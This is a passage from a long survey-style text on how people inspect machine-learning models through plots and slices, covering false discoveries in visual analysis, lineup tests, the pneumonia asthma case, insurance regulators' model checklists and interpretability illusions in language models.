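On average, more than 60 percent of a student's statements were false. Zgraggen's thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018), breaks down the 155 statements the students made. Of the 119 that claimed some pattern existed, 91 were false. The other 36 claimed that there was no pattern, and only one of them was false.

These rates depend heavily on how many real patterns the researchers put in the data. Twelve variables form 66 pairs, and only 6 were related, so someone picking pairs at random would be wrong 91 percent of the time. Zgraggen also warns that the error rate may vary greatly between users, tools and datasets.

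To find out whether statistical tests could filter out the false statements, the researchers turned each statement into a testable claim about a mean, a variance, the shape of a distribution, a correlation or a ranking. For example, one student wrote that people over 55 seem to sleep less on average than younger people. The researchers treated this as a comparison of two means. They shuffled the records between the two groups many times and checked how often chance alone produced such a large difference.

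Some statements were too vague to sort from the text alone, so the researchers showed each student a recording of their session, with their eye movements drawn on top, and asked what they had been comparing. These reviews also turned up 620 comparisons that the students had made but not reported, or four for every pattern they reported. Students had usually left these out because nothing looked interesting.

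The unreported comparisons matter because of how corrections for multiple testing work. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those it accepts. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05\,\frac{k}{m}.$$

A typical student reported about 6 patterns and made about 28 comparisons in all. If only one pattern passes, its p-value must be below $0.05/6 \approx 0.008$ when $m$ is the number of reported patterns, but below $0.05/28 \approx 0.002$ when $m$ is the total number of comparisons.

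When the researchers tested the statements on the data the students had explored and corrected only for the reported patterns, 11 percent of the accepted patterns were false. Testing on a fresh dataset from the same source reduced this to around 5 percent, as did going back to the original data and correcting for all comparisons, reported or not. An inspector without fresh data can therefore still control false findings, but only with a record of everything they looked at. A plotting program can easily count the plots someone opened, but recording what they were looking for in each one is much harder.

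### Paying people for correct decisions

Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, object that nobody can call a 60 percent error rate too high without knowing what errors cost. The students in the earlier study lost nothing by reporting a doubtful pattern, and their plots didn't show how uncertain an average was. Sarma and colleagues paid 180 online participants and added bonuses for those who scored well enough. Participants saw 12, 16 or 20 graphs at once, one per sales region, and each graph was based on the profits of 20 of the region's 200 stores. They had to decide for each region whether the average store made a profit. About 70 percent of the regions did not, and the points strongly discouraged false alarms:

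| Decision | Region is profitable | Region is not profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as profitable | +50 | −150 |
| Marked as not profitable | −40 | +10 |

A third of the participants saw only a dot for each store. Another third saw the average with an interval around it, and the rest saw a curve showing how likely each possible value of the average was. Of the regions people marked as profitable, 39 percent were false discoveries with the intervals and 34 percent with the curves. With the dots, the share was higher than the roughly 45 percent from an ordinary statistical test without correction. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the share stayed below 20 percent.

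Performance varied widely within each group. Of the people who saw the curves, 32 percent finished with a positive score, close to what the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure earned, while 35 percent did worse than the uncorrected test. Nobody who saw the dots finished with a positive score. Most of them counted the dots above and below zero, which can mislead when a few stores have very large profits or losses. However, people who saw the intervals or curves missed more of the profitable regions.

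The rate of false alarms per graph hardly changed between 12 and 20 graphs, and only two participants described a strategy that took account of the other graphs in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people may not have adjusted to the number of comparisons, but it isn't clear that they should have. The points add up across graphs, so the best decision about one region depends on its own data and on how common profitable regions are, not on how many graphs are on the screen.

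The study weakens the earlier result less than it first appears to. Sarma and colleagues compare their 34 and 39 percent with the earlier study's 60 percent, but that was the share of all statements that were wrong. The comparable figure is 74 percent, the average share of each student's claims of a pattern that were false. Part of the gap probably comes from the task, because 30 percent of the regions were profitable in their study, whereas only about 10 percent of the variable pairs were related in the earlier one. Sarma and colleagues also cite an experiment by Battle and Heer in which people answered specific questions about a dataset and made errors at most 25 percent of the time. People seem to make fewer false claims when they have a definite question than when they search freely.

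All three groups received the same incentives, so the experiment shows that the display matters but not whether the payments helped. A comparable display for slices would overlay the curves from models retrained on several resampled versions of the data. A dip that appeared in only one curve would immediately look doubtful.

### The lineup test

In *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics*, Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) proposed treating a plot as a test statistic and the person looking at it as the test. In their lineup test, a viewer who hasn't seen the real plot tries to pick it out from 19 noise plots. If there is nothing to find, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot by luck. Goldstein and colleagues later applied the test to ICE curves.

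A single viewer can provide stronger evidence only by looking at more noise plots, and *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (2014) points out that a person can look at only a limited number. Adding viewers is easier. If five people choose independently, the chance that two or more pick the real plot by luck is 2.3 percent, and the chance that three or more do is about 0.1 percent.

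Viewers of the same lineup aren't independent. If the real plot happens to look odd by chance, it will look odd to all of them. An example in *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) shows how much this could matter. Of 73 viewers, 11 picked the real plot, when between three and four would be expected to by chance. The binomial formula, which assumes independent viewers, gives a p-value of about 0.001, but the paper reports 0.0171.

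In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) compared people viewing residual plots with formal tests. Residuals are the differences between actual outcomes and a model's predictions, and they scatter evenly around zero if a linear model fits well. The researchers simulated data with one of two faults, either a curved pattern the model left out or an uneven spread. To make the noise plots, they drew random numbers, removed the part that the model's inputs could explain, and rescaled the rest to match the size of the real residuals.

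In the experiment, 443 participants made 7,974 judgements of 1,152 lineups. The researchers included 36 lineups of pure noise to find out how strongly viewers agree when there is nothing to see. The main comparison used lineups with evenly spread predictions, and eleven people judged each one. The table shows how often each method detected the fault at the 5 percent level.

| Fault | Formal test designed for it | Human viewers |
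|---|---|---|
| Curved pattern | 69% | 32% |
| Uneven spread | 76% | 56% |

Every lineup in the table contained a real fault, so the viewers missed 68 percent of the curved patterns and 44 percent of the uneven spreads. They caught only one fault that the formal test had missed. Li and colleagues see these results as an argument for plots, because many of the faults that only the formal tests detected were too slight to matter in practice. That is reasonable when choosing a regression model, but less reassuring when looking for failures, since a feature that is barely visible in a plot can still seriously harm a few people.

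The formal tests had the advantage of being designed to detect specific patterns. The test for uneven spread was poor at finding curves, and the test for curves lost much of its power when the curve had many bends, because its standard setting is suited to simpler shapes. The viewers needed no such settings. According to *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014), Majumder and colleagues found in earlier experiments that viewers could match or beat formal tests in some scenarios. Li and colleagues mention that the viewers most clearly outperformed the formal test when contaminated data violated its assumptions.

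### What the noise plots would have to be for slices

A slice of a fixed model has no sampling noise. Running the model again on the same inputs gives the same curve, so any dip in the curve is part of the model's behaviour. The noise comes from training on a limited number of cases, and a model trained on another sample might have no dip. The error rates from the experiments above therefore don't carry over directly to slices. An inspector who reads the toy loan model's slice correctly will be right that the model adds 20 points at age 62, but could still be wrong to claim that older people with large debts really default more often, or that the step is a fault.

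The noise plots have to come from models trained on noisy data. Jittering the real curve wouldn't work, because the real one would stand out as the only smooth curve. Nor would shuffling the outcomes, which would leave nothing to learn, so that the real slice could stand out just because the inputs matter. To test for a sudden step in the loan model, an inspector could adapt Goldstein and colleagues' procedure:

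1. Fit a smooth model that has no steps to the bank's data.
2. Use its predicted probabilities to simulate which applicants default, and repeat this 19 times.
3. Train the original kind of model on each simulated dataset, with the original settings.
4. Draw the same slices through the same anchor points for all 20 models, and choose the most suspicious slice from each model by the same rule.
5. Put these 20 slices in a lineup and show them to someone who hasn't seen the real one.

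The fourth step corrects for the search. Savvides, Henelius and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure*, distinguish multiple comparisons within a view from those between views. An inspector might look for ten kinds of oddity in one map. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of appearing in a sound map, the false-alarm rate is 9.6 percent per map, and 190 maps will produce about 18 false alarms instead of 9 or 10. An ordinary lineup corrects for comparisons within a view, because the noise plots offer just as many chances to see something odd. It doesn't correct for comparisons between views if the inspector picks the strangest of 190 maps and compares it with 19 randomly chosen ones. The inspector has to compare it with the strangest map from each of the other models instead.

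The alternative is a separate lineup for each of the 190 maps. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5 percent, each lineup would need a p-value below $0.05/190 \approx 0.00026$. Three independent viewers who all picked the real map would be enough, since $0.05^3 = 0.000125$, but together they would have to look at 11,400 plots. Choosing the most suspicious map from each of 20 models means screening 3,800 maps. A computer can do this if someone can write a rule for what counts as suspicious. A person doing it must not know which model is the real one. Either way, the inspector has to train 19 extra models, which is easy for a small loan model but expensive for a large neural network.

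As with interactions, a step learned from noise still changes the model's predictions. If viewers can't tell the real slice from the others in the lineup, a data analyst might ignore the step, but the inspector has a reason to fix the model, because there is no good evidence for the 20-point penalty. If the real slice does stand out, the step may reflect a genuine relationship that the model should use.

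A lineup can't reveal failures on slices that nobody drew. Buja and colleagues use the term "missed discovery" for structure that an analyst doesn't know exists.

### From examples of failure to a description

An inspector who sees only real failures can still draw the wrong conclusion about where the model fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with a neural network that detects objects in photographs. They showed people groups of 20 images on which the network often failed. The paper calls these groups slices, but they are subsets of the data, and participants did not see a curve or map of the network's output.

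Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, formed groups of similar images on which the network made many errors. A third set of groups contained randomly chosen errors. Fifteen students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 groups and described where they thought the network did badly, such as on images of broccoli on pizza. The researchers searched for more images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object overall.

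Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching images to check, 51 percent were correct. The rate was 73 percent for Domino, 49 percent for PlaneSpot and 35 percent for the random errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant. These figures depend on the 20-point threshold, but the ranking stayed the same at every threshold the researchers tried.

Descriptions that fitted the images well were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all descriptions of the two algorithms' groups. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the algorithms search for errors. A group may contain images of broccoli with pizza that the network gets wrong, but leave out the many similar images that it handles well. Three students described each group, and all three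 gave the same description for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups.

We can learn little about slices from the percentages, but inspectors using slices could easily make the same mistake of generalising from selected failures. Section pursuit and lack-of-fit tours also pick out unusual or badly predicted cases, and an inspector has to guess how far the failure extends beyond the plot. In the toy loan model, someone who sees the step at a debt of 40 might conclude that the model penalises everyone over 62. If one older applicant in ten owes more than 30, this conclusion is wrong for the other nine. Johnson and colleagues recommend looking for examples that contradict a description, which is easy here because the inspector can make up older applicants with various debts and run the model on them.

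## Records of real reviews: what inspection of curves has caught and missed

In a real review, unlike in an experiment, nobody knows all the faults in the model, so the records mostly describe the ones reviewers caught. The records of one well-documented case, a model of pneumonia patients, also describe suspicious patterns that an earlier team had missed.

### A rule about asthma

In the mid-1990s, a US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.) The project also tried a less accurate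 system that produced readable rules. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the system learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

The project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit might send these patients home.

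The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as removing that input, but they worried about similar patterns they couldn't see. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

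The asthma problem was therefore first found by reading a rule rather than a curve. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pair terms to one of the project's datasets. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9 percent had died, and had 46 inputs. The model's terms add up to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of death. It used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so 56 plots showed the whole model. On patients held out for testing, its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The plot for asthma showed the same pattern as the old rule, with a lower predicted risk for patients who had asthma.

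Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting this term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. We can't judge this correction by its accuracy on the held-out patients, because they received the same intensive care. The corrected model would probably predict their deaths slightly less accurately. To justify the correction, we need to know how hospitals treat asthma and what they would do with the predictions.

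This fault was easy to catch because it involved a single yes-or-no input, and most people would expect asthma to make pneumonia more dangerous. The 56 plots also showed all of the additive model's behaviour, and by 2015 the researchers knew about the asthma rule before they drew the curve. If a neural network lowered the predicted risk only for asthma patients under 40 with normal blood tests, an inspector could easily miss it.

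### The other suspicious curves

Two other curves are better evidence of what plots can reveal, because nobody had flagged them beforehand. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause as for asthma, that these patients may receive earlier and more aggressive care. Researchers on the 1990s project had not recognised either problem, even though their rules and regression were readable. The paper doesn't report whether those older models had learned the two patterns, so we can't tell whether the researchers overlooked them or never had a chance to see them.

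The team also noticed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, a gap that Chen and colleagues later studied in more detail. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney trouble, also reflected how data were recorded. Most patients had a value of zero because nobody had measured it or because staff assumed it was normal. The model predicted a lower risk for unmeasured patients, probably because doctors didn't order the test for patients who looked healthy.

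The curve over age was harder to judge. Predicted risk jumped at 67 and again at 86, then fell after 100. Caruana and colleagues thought the first jump might reflect changes in activity and health insurance at retirement. They considered two explanations for the second, a change in how doctors treat people over 85 or an artefact of the model, and suggested training on another sample to see if the jump reappeared. They doubted that the fall after 100 was real, because the data included very few patients over 95 and the error bars were wide.

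In *GAM Changer*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) found the same fall in their own additive model of the pneumonia data. The model gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger. A random forest and an XGBoost model, which had almost the same accuracy as the additive model, had also learned the fall, but it was harder to detect in them. An additive model can therefore help reviewers find faults that a less readable model shares, though it can't show faults that only the less readable model has.

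Inspection becomes much harder as the number of plots grows. Caruana and colleagues also trained an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, which would take about 67 hours to view at one minute per plot. They presented the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients, rather than examining the full model.

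They recommend sorting the terms by importance when there are too many to check. Sorting by the loss of accuracy when a term is removed would put a rare fault near the bottom of the list, but they also mention sorting by the largest contribution a term makes for any patient, which could put the same fault near the top.

### What a physician did with the curves

Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a tool that lets people edit an additive model by reshaping its curves on screen. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes how a physician on the team used it to edit a model that predicted which of 26,564 child patients would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician discussed the edits with three other researchers on a video call.

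The curve over body temperature had roughly the expected U shape, since both fever and a very low temperature can be signs of sepsis, but it also had a peak near 96°F. The physician saw no reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F, and drew a straight line across the peak. The predicted risk also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had delayed treatment to see whether fever medicine would work. The physician flattened this dip so that children in that range wouldn't look healthier than they were, then removed several smaller dips at higher temperatures.

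The physician considered it "deeply safer" to remove unpredictable behaviour, since a child whose temperature fell in one of the dips might die as a result. But smoothing can also remove real information. When Caruana and colleagues replaced the continuous inputs in the pneumonia model with ranges chosen by medical experts, the AUC fell by about 0.01. A model with smoother curves was also less accurate. They concluded that some of the extra detail was probably real.

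Reviewers can also accept an explanation for an odd curve too easily. The sepsis model used breathing rate as the difference from normal for the child's age, and its predicted risk was lowest at about five breaths a minute below normal. The team accepted this because healthy adults take 12 to 15 breaths a minute, while the official normal range goes up to 20. The explanation may also hold for the children the model was built for, but people can talk themselves into accepting a fault, as some of Kaur and colleagues' participants did with the spike at age 38.

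GAM Changer has some protection against bad edits. After each edit, it recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients, those in the edited range, or a subset such as women. It also shows how the affected patients differ from the rest. For example, an edit to the risk of the oldest patients affects more women than men, because women live longer. Seven data scientists from finance, healthcare and media found the tool easy to use. In 2022 the team expected a large hospital to adapt the edited sepsis model. The edits and the planned use show that people are willing to act on what they see in curves, but not that their edits improve care.

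### Equally accurate models with different curves

Editing a curve changes one model, but another model trained on the same data might have a different curve. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compares three additive models trained by different algorithms on the COMPAS data about reoffending. The models were similarly accurate, but one model's curves led to a different conclusion from the other two's about whether the data contained racial bias.

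As an extreme example, suppose that in a bank's data, all applicants of one race live in one postal district and everyone else lives in another. One model adds 10 points to an applicant's predicted risk for being of that race, while a second adds 10 points for living in that district. The models make the same prediction for every applicant in the data, so no accuracy test on those data can distinguish them. But the curve of predicted risk against race has a 10-point step for the first model and is flat for the second.

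Real correlations are weaker, but an algorithm that prefers to use few inputs can still move the effect of race into a correlated input. Each curve describes its model correctly, but both models in the example give applicants of one race higher risk scores. A reviewer should therefore compare several models to learn what the data contain, and should also compare a model's average predictions for different groups to learn how it treats them.

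### How insurance regulators use plots

US insurance regulators routinely review plots like these. When an insurer wants to use a predictive model to set car or home insurance prices, state regulators may ask for evidence that the model is sound and lawful. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states coordinate, has written guidance on what to ask for. Its staff had reviewed tree-based models, additive models and neural networks before they had guidance for them (Kloese, 2021, *Random Forest Models*).

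NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) covers random forests and boosted trees. It ranks each item from 1 to 4. Reviewers need Level 1 items to begin and Level 2 items to continue with all but the most basic models. Level 3 is for concerns that remain after that, and Level 4 is for the most serious ones. These are the items most relevant to inspecting slices:

| What the reviewer may ask for | Level |
|---|---|
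| At least one plot for every input, and a rational explanation of the relationship | 1 |
| The reason for any interaction used, and its impact | 1 |
| The maximum depth of the trees | 1 |
| Agreement between the plots and the expected direction of each effect | 2 |
| Correlations between the inputs | 3 |
| Tests of whether a small change in one input causes a large change in price | 3 |
| A way to calculate the price for a given customer | 3 |
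| A list of inputs that the insurer considered but left out | 4 |

The plots can be partial dependence, ALE or Shapley plots. If the insurer can't explain a relationship, the guidance suggests closer scrutiny. It also warns that partial dependence calculations assume independent inputs. A reviewer could use the correlations between inputs to judge whether this is a concern, but they are only a Level 3 item.

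No item requires a plot of two inputs together. The request to explain interactions suits a model whose interactions someone chose, but in a tree-based model they arise during training. The maximum depth gives the reviewer some idea of what the plots could miss, because if each tree is limited to four splits in a row, an interaction can involve at most four inputs. A model with 30 inputs has 27,405 possible groups of four, but the guidance requires only 30 plots. NAIC considers a depth of eight or more "extremely high".

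The price calculator may be the most useful item for finding interactions, although it comes at Level 3. According to the guidance, regulators could use it to test the effect of small changes themselves. They could then draw slices through customers they choose instead of relying on averages prepared by the insurer. NAIC admits that this may not be feasible when the inputs are hard to obtain, as with credit or driving data.

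NAIC's *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025) includes a draft of newer checklists that divides the items into "essential" and "sometimes needed". For tree-based models, one plot per input is essential, with commentary on why the relationships are reasonable. The correlations are now essential too. The draft still has no item for two-input plots. A diagram of the first tree in each model is essential, but full documentation of every tree is only sometimes needed. One insurers' association had objected that a model can contain thousands of trees and that nobody could list every possible combination of inputs.

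Another association, representing mutual insurers, wanted to remove the rational explanations from the checklist for linear models because they are subjective. Five reviewers of the draft wanted to keep them. The objection has some merit, since people can find a reason for almost any curve. Even a correct explanation doesn't make a curve safe to use. The doctors in the pneumonia project could explain the asthma pattern, and their explanation showed why the model was dangerous. Still, asking for reasons makes an insurer look at each curve and gives the regulator something to challenge.

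States can set their own requirements. Arizona DIFI's *Predictive Modeling Checklist* (February 2024) asks for correlations, a rational explanation of each input, and plots that compare actual and predicted outcomes for each input. It doesn't ask for partial dependence plots or two-input plots. Plots of actual against predicted outcomes can reveal errors that partial dependence plots can't, but they can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model overcharges older drivers with high mileage and younger drivers with low mileage by $100, and undercharges the other two combinations by $100. If all four groups are the same size, the plots for age and mileage both show a perfect match even though every price is wrong.

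Missing data can cause problems in insurance as well as in medicine. In NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force August 11, 2025, Minutes* (2025), a Pennsylvania regulator asked whether customers could face large price rises just because a data vendor had added them to its database. A consultant replied that they would then have a more accurate price. A plot that includes "unknown" as an input value would show how far the model's average prediction changes when an unknown value becomes known.

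It is much harder to learn what faults these reviews have caught. According to the draft manual from NAIC (2025), its staff write technical reports but don't recommend accepting or rejecting a model. They don't separately test whether a model has a disparate impact or whether its inputs are correlated with unlawful characteristics. The states decide whether a model complies with their laws, and only regulators can read the NAIC reports. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025) records that the task force responsible for the manual adopted it in autumn 2025. The summary and the August minutes together list eight closed sessions on rate filings between April and November. The checklists are good evidence of what regulators ask to see, but they don't show how often a plot has led a state to reject a model.

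Developers can also build models that look neutral in averaged plots, which matters when the company under review prepares the plots.

### What case reports can count

The pneumonia case shows that people can find dangerous patterns by reading curves, but not how often they do, because that would require knowing how many patterns they missed. In the *Transparent ML* slides about the asthma rule, Caruana (2017) asked which other bad patterns the rule-learning system had failed to find. The two suspicious curves from 2015 partly answer this, but there could be others that nobody has noticed.

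Published cases are also a selective sample. A review that finds an alarming curve makes a better paper than one that finds nothing, whether or not the model in the latter had faults. Many of the cases come from the same circle of researchers. Caruana, for example, co-wrote both papers on GAM Changer and Lengerich and colleagues' study of round-number thresholds in medicine. These researchers know additive models and medical data unusually well, so a typical reviewer might catch less.

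Real reviews could give a rough detection rate if two teams inspected the same model without talking to each other. Suppose the first team finds eight faults and the second finds six, four of which the first team also found. The second team caught half of the faults that the first team found, so its six faults are probably about half of the total. The model would then have about 12 faults, of which the two teams together found 10.

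The pneumonia reviews can't be used for such an estimate, because the 2015 team already knew about asthma. Even with independent teams, the estimate assumes that the faults one team finds are no easier for the other team to find than any other faults. Both teams will tend to catch the obvious faults, so the estimated total will be too low. Both will also miss any fault that leaves no visible trace in the plots, however carefully they look, and comparing their lists won't reveal that it exists.

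## Experiments on neural networks and language models

An insurance regulator can ask for a plot of a model's output against a driver's age because age is one of the model's inputs and its meaning is clear. In an image, changing a single pixel rarely matters. A language model takes tokens as input, which are words or pieces of words. OLMo, an open language model, has 50,304 tokens with no natural order, so they can't serve as the horizontal axis of such a plot.

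The inspector has to choose the axes before drawing a slice. A slice can run from one real example towards another, or follow a direction in the numbers the network computes internally. It can also consist of versions of a prompt that differ in one or two features, such as tone.

### Maps of a language model's decisions

Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by giving language models a task with two numeric inputs. The prompt listed points as pairs of numbers, each with one of two labels, and ended with a new point for the model to label. The researchers tested every point on a 50 by 50 grid this way and coloured the grid by the model's answers. The models ranged from a version of Llama with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-4o.

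In the simplest task, a straight line separates the two labels. Classical methods trained on such points produced smooth boundaries, but the language models' maps were fragmented, even with 128 examples in the prompt. Accuracy on 100 held-out points barely reflected this fragmentation. It tended to rise with the number of examples, and for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B it remained comparable to that of the classical methods.

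If a model mislabels 1 percent of cases, a test set of only 100 points has a 37 percent chance of containing none of those cases. The test points also come from the same distribution as the examples, whereas the grid covers the whole rectangle around them. Some of the stray patches may therefore lie where the model has to extrapolate and few test points fall.

Each map shows everything the model does with one prompt, up to the resolution of the grid, but the prompt acts as the anchor point, so changing it can change the map. Shuffling the same 32 examples changed Llama-3-8B's map, and swapping the label names "Foo" and "Bar" flipped predictions. Storing Llama-2-7B's weights with 4 bits instead of 8 also flipped some predictions, mainly where the model was least certain. Further training on 1,000 similar tasks smoothed Llama-3-8B's boundaries more when it adjusted the embedding or attention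 layers than when it adjusted only the final layer. The maps show that a model can have both high accuracy and a ragged boundary. They don't show how current models would do on this task, since much stronger models have replaced all of these.

*Decision Potential Surface* (2025) extends the formal definition of a decision boundary from classifiers to language models. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) takes a point in a 4,096-dimensional space where two next tokens are nearly tied and draws three planes through it. Each plane extends only $10^{-8}$ in either direction, yet the winning token changes back and forth many times in all three.

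The paper concludes that the instability "pervades the entire 4096-dimensional embedding space". Three planes are weak evidence for that, especially since they share an axis and an anchor point chosen because its top tokens were nearly tied. At this scale, rounding in the computer's arithmetic probably decides which token scores highest. The slices don't show how the model behaves on inputs where one token has a clear lead.

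### Slices through a network's activations

As a language model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers called the token's activations. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, recorded the activations after the first layer of OLMo-7B for three prompts. Treating each prompt's activations as a point, they drew the plane through all three, replaced the real activations with other points on the plane, and ran the remaining layers. They coloured each point by how closely the output matched the output for each original prompt.

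In the untrained network, the colours blended smoothly. During training, the plane broke into solid patches with sharp edges. Janiak and colleagues also moved in a straight line from one prompt's activation to another's, for 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. Typically the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again, and the jump was steeper in larger models and after more training. In a small model, the change was more gradual for pairs of similar prompts, such as two that ended in "mist" and "dust". They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

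Flat patches with sharp edges are hard to inspect, because a slice that stays inside one patch shows almost no variation and no slope that would indicate a nearby edge. A random plane in OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions would make a nearly straight edge look about 45 times too far away, by Fawzi and colleagues' formula. A slice that passes through the activations of a second prompt with a different output avoids this problem, because the output must change somewhere between the two. But this method only finds edges between prompts the inspector chose to compare.

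Points between two natural activations are synthetic, and there may be no text that produces them. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural activations sit in separate basins with barriers between them, while synthetic ones mostly share a single basin.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) finds that the flat stretches differ between directions that seem to carry meaning and baseline directions, so the choice of axis affects what a slice shows. The paper leaves open why the flat stretches exist. The network might be correcting errors, might have learned to be robust, or might be moving unnatural activations back towards natural ones. If the last explanation is right, a flat slice mostly shows how the network handles activations it never receives in use.

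An axis may have a clear meaning in only one part of activation space. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with up to 32,000 local regions, each with its own ten directions of variation. If that description is accurate, an axis that separates polite from rude text at one anchor could mean something else at another.

### Views that misled by accident

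*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a low-dimensional view that matches a network on familiar data also matches it on new data. Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The network decides which earlier bracket to use by comparing internal vectors, a step called attention. Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 training sequences to find the directions that captured most of these vectors' variation, then ran the network with only the first few of those directions.

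With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the full one on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the full network was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only those four directions would have expected the full network to fail where it succeeded. Another simplification forced the network to attend to a single earlier bracket. It did slightly better than the full network when the nesting was deeper than in training, so it would have made an inspector too optimistic about the full network.

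They then tested networks that predict the next character of computer code, keeping 16 of 64 dimensions in one attention component at a time. The worst case was predicting a name that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one component reduced agreement with the full network to 75 percent on Java, the language it was trained on, and to as little as 61 percent on other languages. More deeply nested Java code caused no noticeable gap in agreement, so new kinds of data don't always make a simplified network less faithful to the full one.

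Friedman and colleagues suggest that a feature can account for little of the variation in the training data and still matter on new data. A view that keeps only the directions of greatest variation would leave out such a feature. Their networks were small, and they simplified one component at a time, so it is unknown how much such a view would miss in a large language model.

Plots of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, have the same weakness. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) plots a Gemma model's activations for two contrasting sets of prompts. A flat plane could separate the sets only after the paper added a third component to the two-dimensional plot. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), a picture based on three components made the background of an image look messy. Blurring the network's features slightly before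 computing the components revealed the tiles in the background, which the features had represented all along.

Inspecting a single direction can mislead too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked 624,712 sentences from four datasets by their position along various directions in the activations of BERT, an early language model. This is a projection onto one axis, not a slice. They read the top ten sentences from each dataset. For one neuron, the pattern differed between datasets. The top sentences from the website Quora asked what songs mean, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

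Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was top-ranked or random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the 25 sets for neurons, 82 percent of the 33 sets for random directions, and 14 percent of the 29 sets of random sentences. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the datasets, but this average must come from few neurons because the 25 sets were spread over four datasets. The result for random directions is the most worrying because it means a clear pattern is no evidence that a direction is special.

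Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion partly by how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and neighbouring sentences are similar. The sentences farthest along almost any direction therefore form a cluster of similar sentences, which differs between datasets. The researchers recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets.

Researchers now often get their directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites evidence that these directions can change a lot with the random seed, and that unsuitable training data can add directions that reflect the data instead of the model. Repeating the training with different seeds helps identify the better directions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), directions that reappeared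 across seeds were about 4.5 times as likely to get a perfect score on a test of how well a description predicts a direction's activity.

A readable label can be an incomplete description of a direction. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) finds that 82.1 percent of 722 directions labelled by people share their label with at least one other, and 101 of them are labelled "plural nouns". *DECODE* (2026) describes directions that seem to track one concept but have arbitrary exceptions, in which a different direction becomes active instead. Checking one direction at a time misses these exceptions, much as one-input plots miss interactions.

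In 2023, Makelov and colleagues used the phrase "interpretability illusion" for a different problem with methods that swap part of a network's activations between inputs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argued that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also blamed the illusions seen in practice on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the methods. Neither argument concerns the changes across datasets that Bolukbasi and Friedman found.

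### How many parts of a prompt interact

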